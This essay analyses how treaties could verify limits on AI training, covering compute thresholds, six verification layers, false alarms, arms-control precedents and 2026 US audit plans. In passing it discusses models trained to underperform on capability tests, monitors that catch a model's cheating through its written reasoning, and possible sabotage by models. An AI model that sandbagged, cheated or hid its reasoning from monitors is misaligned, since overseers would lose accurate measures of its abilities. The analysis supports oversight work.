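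1. Repeating the declared training produces these weights.
2. Nobody could feasibly have produced another valid history for them, so the developer really trained the model this way.
3. The model scored below the agreed limit on tests of dangerous abilities.

A successful forgery would refute the second statement but not the others, so a limit on dangerous abilities would survive.

A treaty could also fall back on capping the computing power each party may own. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would then only have to establish that nobody has large undeclared clusters, not what the declared ones are doing. But such a cap would limit harmless uses of the chips as well.

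Compute triggers need a capability test and a fixed schedule for revision. A rule could apply to any model that exceeds either a compute threshold or an agreed test score. It would then cover a capable model trained with little compute, as well as a large model whose developer had trained it to do badly on the test.

If training becomes six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a compute threshold meant to catch a fixed ability is six times too high after one year and 216 times too high after three. Revising it every six months would keep the error below a factor of about 2.5. But as the threshold falls, inspectors have to find more small training runs. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime can hold back a given ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to gain time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

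Finally, each safety claim should come with a test result that would suspend it. Suppose a developer uses a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and claims that the monitor catches at least 80 percent of the model's cheating. Every month, the developer tests the monitor on 100 new cases of cheating that it has confirmed by other means, such as inspecting the code the model wrote. The claim is suspended if the monitor catches fewer than 72 of them.

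If the true rate were still 80 percent, about 2 percent of tests would suspend the claim by chance, or one every four years. If the rate had fallen to 60 percent, a single test would detect the drop 99 percent of the time. During a suspension, the developer could require a person to approve the model's riskier actions. The rule must not use a measurement that can improve while safety gets worse, like the number of suspicious words in the reasoning of Google's model.

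### Six layers of verification

Using several methods at once is the most obvious protection against a false assumption. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification. Each layer is a group of methods with similar assumptions and is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | What it depends on | What could also weaken another layer |
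|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they computed | Nobody can secretly tamper with the chips or their firmware | Code or data built to mislead the Verifier, which could also fool re-runs |
| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data passing between chips | Analysts can work out from the samples which program ran | A flaw in the trusted chips used for re-running |
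| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate total computing, and re-runs check the declared work | Re-runs expose false declarations, and the estimates are accurate | The same flaw, or code or data built to mislead the Verifier |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Someone who knows about the violation is willing to report it | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | People involved cannot lie convincingly | A small, loyal team |
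| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | The agencies can get access | A small team under close surveillance |

Each layer has to establish four things: that declarations of chip use are accurate, that the declared uses follow the rules, that known clusters do no undeclared work, and that no hidden clusters exist. A Prover that cheats will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If the layers together catch 97 percent of false declarations but only half of hidden clusters, a Prover that can build a hidden cluster has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection.

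Suppose that three layers each catch 70 percent of violations and that their failures are independent. All three miss a violation with probability 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, so together they catch 97.3 percent. Now suppose that two of them share an assumption with a 20 percent chance of being false, and that both catch nothing if it is. The chance of detection becomes

0.8 × 97.3% + 0.2 × 70% = 91.8%.

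The Verifier now misses 8.2 percent of violations, three times as many as before. Two fully independent layers without this weakness would miss 9 percent, so the third layer adds little. If all three layers shared the assumption, they would miss 22.2 percent.

Even 91.8 percent is too optimistic if the Prover knows more than the Verifier does. The figure averages over the cases in which the assumption is true and false. A Prover can wait to cheat until it discovers that the assumption is false, and then only the remaining layer can catch the cheating, with a probability of 70 percent.

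### How independent the six layers are

The two layers that use external devices overlap most. In Baker and colleagues' sketch of network taps, the Verifier re-runs samples of the recorded computations on chips that both sides have secured, and the sensor layer also relies on re-running. Taps on individual chips would require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in a data centre. Taps farther from the chips would capture less of the traffic, and might only supplement re-running instead of providing independent evidence.

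Code or data designed to mislead the Verifier could affect several layers at once. Baker and colleagues warn that it could defeat re-runs and make the chips' signed records misleading. The Prover could also add unnecessary instructions to a program so that a declared task appears to need more computing than it does, which would free chip time for a secret run.

Signed records from the chips do not depend on trajectory uniqueness. If a chip reliably records what it did, the Verifier does not need to infer its history from the weights. But the Verifier must then trust the hardware, and such hardware has a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security features made by Intel and AMD. A flaw built into a chip may be impossible to repair, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

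The three layers that rely on people will weaken together if AI systems take over more of the work. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. Hundreds of people can't easily keep a violation secret, but a dozen managers directing AI agents might. Baker and colleagues expect some people will still be needed, for example to build and maintain data centres. They also suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, although a determined violator could remove that training.

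Layers can also protect each other. Someone trying to put a secret flaw into a chip would normally have to involve many of the manufacturer's employees, any of whom might report it. If developers could train large models on thousands of scattered consumer devices, the layers that monitor AI chips would fail, but participants could still report the training.

A red team could measure some of this overlap by planting violations and recording which layers miss each one. If two layers each miss 30 percent of 200 planted violations and fail independently, about 18 violations should get past both. If 50 get past both, the layers share a weakness. This test cannot reveal a weakness that the red team doesn't know how to exploit, so the Verifier should also list the assumptions behind each layer and calculate what protection would remain if each assumption failed. Until such tests exist, it is safer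 to count the six layers as two or three independent groups.

### What to do with an ambiguous result

Adding layers also puts more honest developers under suspicion. If three layers each falsely flag 2 percent of honest developers, and their errors are independent, 5.9 percent will be flagged at least once.

When violations are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose a Verifier examines 1,000 training runs, ten of which broke the rules, with a test that catches 70 percent of violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest runs. The test will raise about seven correct alarms and 20 false ones. If the Verifier applies a second, independent test with the same error rates to the flagged runs, about five violations and 0.4 honest runs will fail both, so more than 90 percent of the remaining accusations will be correct. The second test helps much less if the same hardware fault can make an honest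 run fail both.

Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly severe responses:

1. Ask the Prover for an explanation.
2. Investigate the suspicious site, team or training run more closely.
3. Use more intrusive methods, for example by letting tests reveal more than "pass" or "fail", or by having inspectors read the code.
4. Demand that some or all of the Prover's clusters stop work during the investigation.
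5. Impose part of the normal penalty, so that a Prover cannot safely build up a serious violation from many ambiguous ones.

For a training run, a closer investigation could mean checking many more segments. If 1 percent of the segments are false, checking 500 instead of 100 raises the chance of finding at least one from 63 to 99.3 percent. The Verifier could also rerun the suspicious segment on several machines to find out whether a faulty chip caused the mismatch.

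According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency often responds to an ambiguous finding by re-establishing the inventory of a facility's nuclear material, which is slow and expensive. It leaves enforcement to others, mainly by reporting apparent violations to the UN Security Council. An AI inspectorate that also left enforcement to others could report a result as unresolved without having to decide on a punishment.

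Arms control treaties have also set up permanent commissions where experts from both sides discuss suspicious findings in private. The United States and the Soviet Union created one in 1972. Such commissions can clear up misunderstandings, but they cannot force a party to admit a violation. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that appeared to break the treaty limiting missile defences. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft, and their government did not admit the violation until 1989.

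Acting quickly on weak evidence also carries risks. In August 1997, instruments detected a tremor near Russia's Arctic test site, and American officials suspected a nuclear test. Further analysis placed the tremor under the sea, and by November the US government had concluded that it was not a nuclear explosion. A regime that imposed penalties after the first alarm would have punished Russia for a nuclear test, although the tremor was an earthquake.

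Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do. This gives the Prover a reason to respond, but the rule should account for what the Verifier requests. An honest developer has little reason to refuse to explain a mismatch, though it may have good reasons not to let a rival state's inspectors read its code.

### Objections

Redundancy costs money, and expensive checks may reduce participation. Shavit contrasts an overhead of 1 percent of spending on training compute with one of 20 percent. For a training run that costs $140 million, those overheads would be $1.4 million and $28 million. Shavit also cites evidence from arms control that the strictest possible verification may make compliance less likely.

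This is a reason to start with tests that use little compute, to re-run only a small part of the training, and not to pay for two layers that would fail together. The memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues use about 1.3 percent of the training compute, so also re-running 2 percent of the segments would bring the total to about 3.3 percent. A whistleblower programme costs little compared with a second set of sensors and does not depend on how neural networks train.

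A treaty obligation can be precise even when the evidence of compliance is uncertain. "No training run above 10²⁵ operations" is a clear prohibition, although an inspector may be only 90 percent sure that a party has complied. This responds to another objection, which is that states need clear lines to know what they may do, and that a threshold that changes every six months or a result expressed as a probability gives lawyers more to argue about.

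A treaty can also specify how its numbers will change. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets the parties tighten its existing limits without ratifying a new treaty. An AI agreement could go further by lowering its threshold on fixed dates unless the parties vote to keep the current one. Without these scheduled reductions, a state that benefited from an outdated threshold could block every revision.

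The secret tests that Shavit favours make forgery riskier but accusations harder to trust. Outsiders cannot measure how often a secret test flags honest developers, and a hostile state could invent a failed test as a pretext. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some methods and keeping others confidential. A good division would let secret tests trigger an investigation but require public, repeatable evidence for any penalty.

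Demanding better evidence first could mean having no rules for years, because proving some of these assumptions requires solving open problems in learning theory. Meanwhile, AI is advancing much faster than political institutions can react. Dario Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models went in four years from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI developers.

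Some measures depend very little on how neural networks train, so governments can adopt them without waiting for proof. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technical methods that are not ready. Inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Baker and colleagues likewise expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to need little preparation. But they think a Prover could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research makes substantial progress.

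Weak verification can do harm. A state that relies on a broken verification scheme may stop looking for violations in other ways, or slow its own AI development while a rival secretly continues. A government that adopts an unproven scheme should therefore publish the assumptions behind it and keep other sources of evidence.

### Auditors and paced development in 2026

These choices became more urgent in late 2026, when AI companies and the US government began to set up outside audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At its launch, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

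In December, the government and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the central goals in the nonbinding accord, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports. Stan lists a deadline for hiring auditors, and January dates for internal control standards and company board reviews.

These deadlines establish who will check the companies and when, but not what an auditor has to assume. An auditor can confirm that a safety team exists, or that a board has reviewed a report, without knowing how neural networks train. Assumptions about training become important when an auditor signs a technical conclusion. To conclude that a model never trained on weapons data, an auditor needs evidence that the training records are true and complete. A conclusion that the company can detect sabotage by its models may depend on the models' written reasoning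 remaining informative. The January standards would be a natural place to require auditors to state such assumptions.

Amodei's November 2026 plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, depends more directly on technical measurements. It calls for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

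The waiting period requires a way to decide when a model is "much stronger". If the law used training compute, a company could avoid the wait by training more efficiently. If it used test scores, a company could train a model to do badly on the tests. Pretraining loss would not work either, for the reasons Kaplan gave.

Blocking a training run before it starts is harder, because there is no finished model to test. The government would have to predict the model's abilities from the planned compute, data and training method. The accuracy of the developer's forecasts for earlier models would show how much to trust such predictions. If those forecasts had often been too low, the government could approve training in stages and test the model at each one.

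Evaluators inside companies would make the plan less dependent on unproven methods. They could watch a training run as it happened instead of reconstructing it later from the weights, so they would rely less on trajectory uniqueness. They could also check whether engineers were using a new model before the waiting period ended, although engineers could still use it secretly on another cluster. This works within a country that can send evaluators into its own companies. An agreement between rival states would need similar access or technical checks that nobody can yet guarantee.
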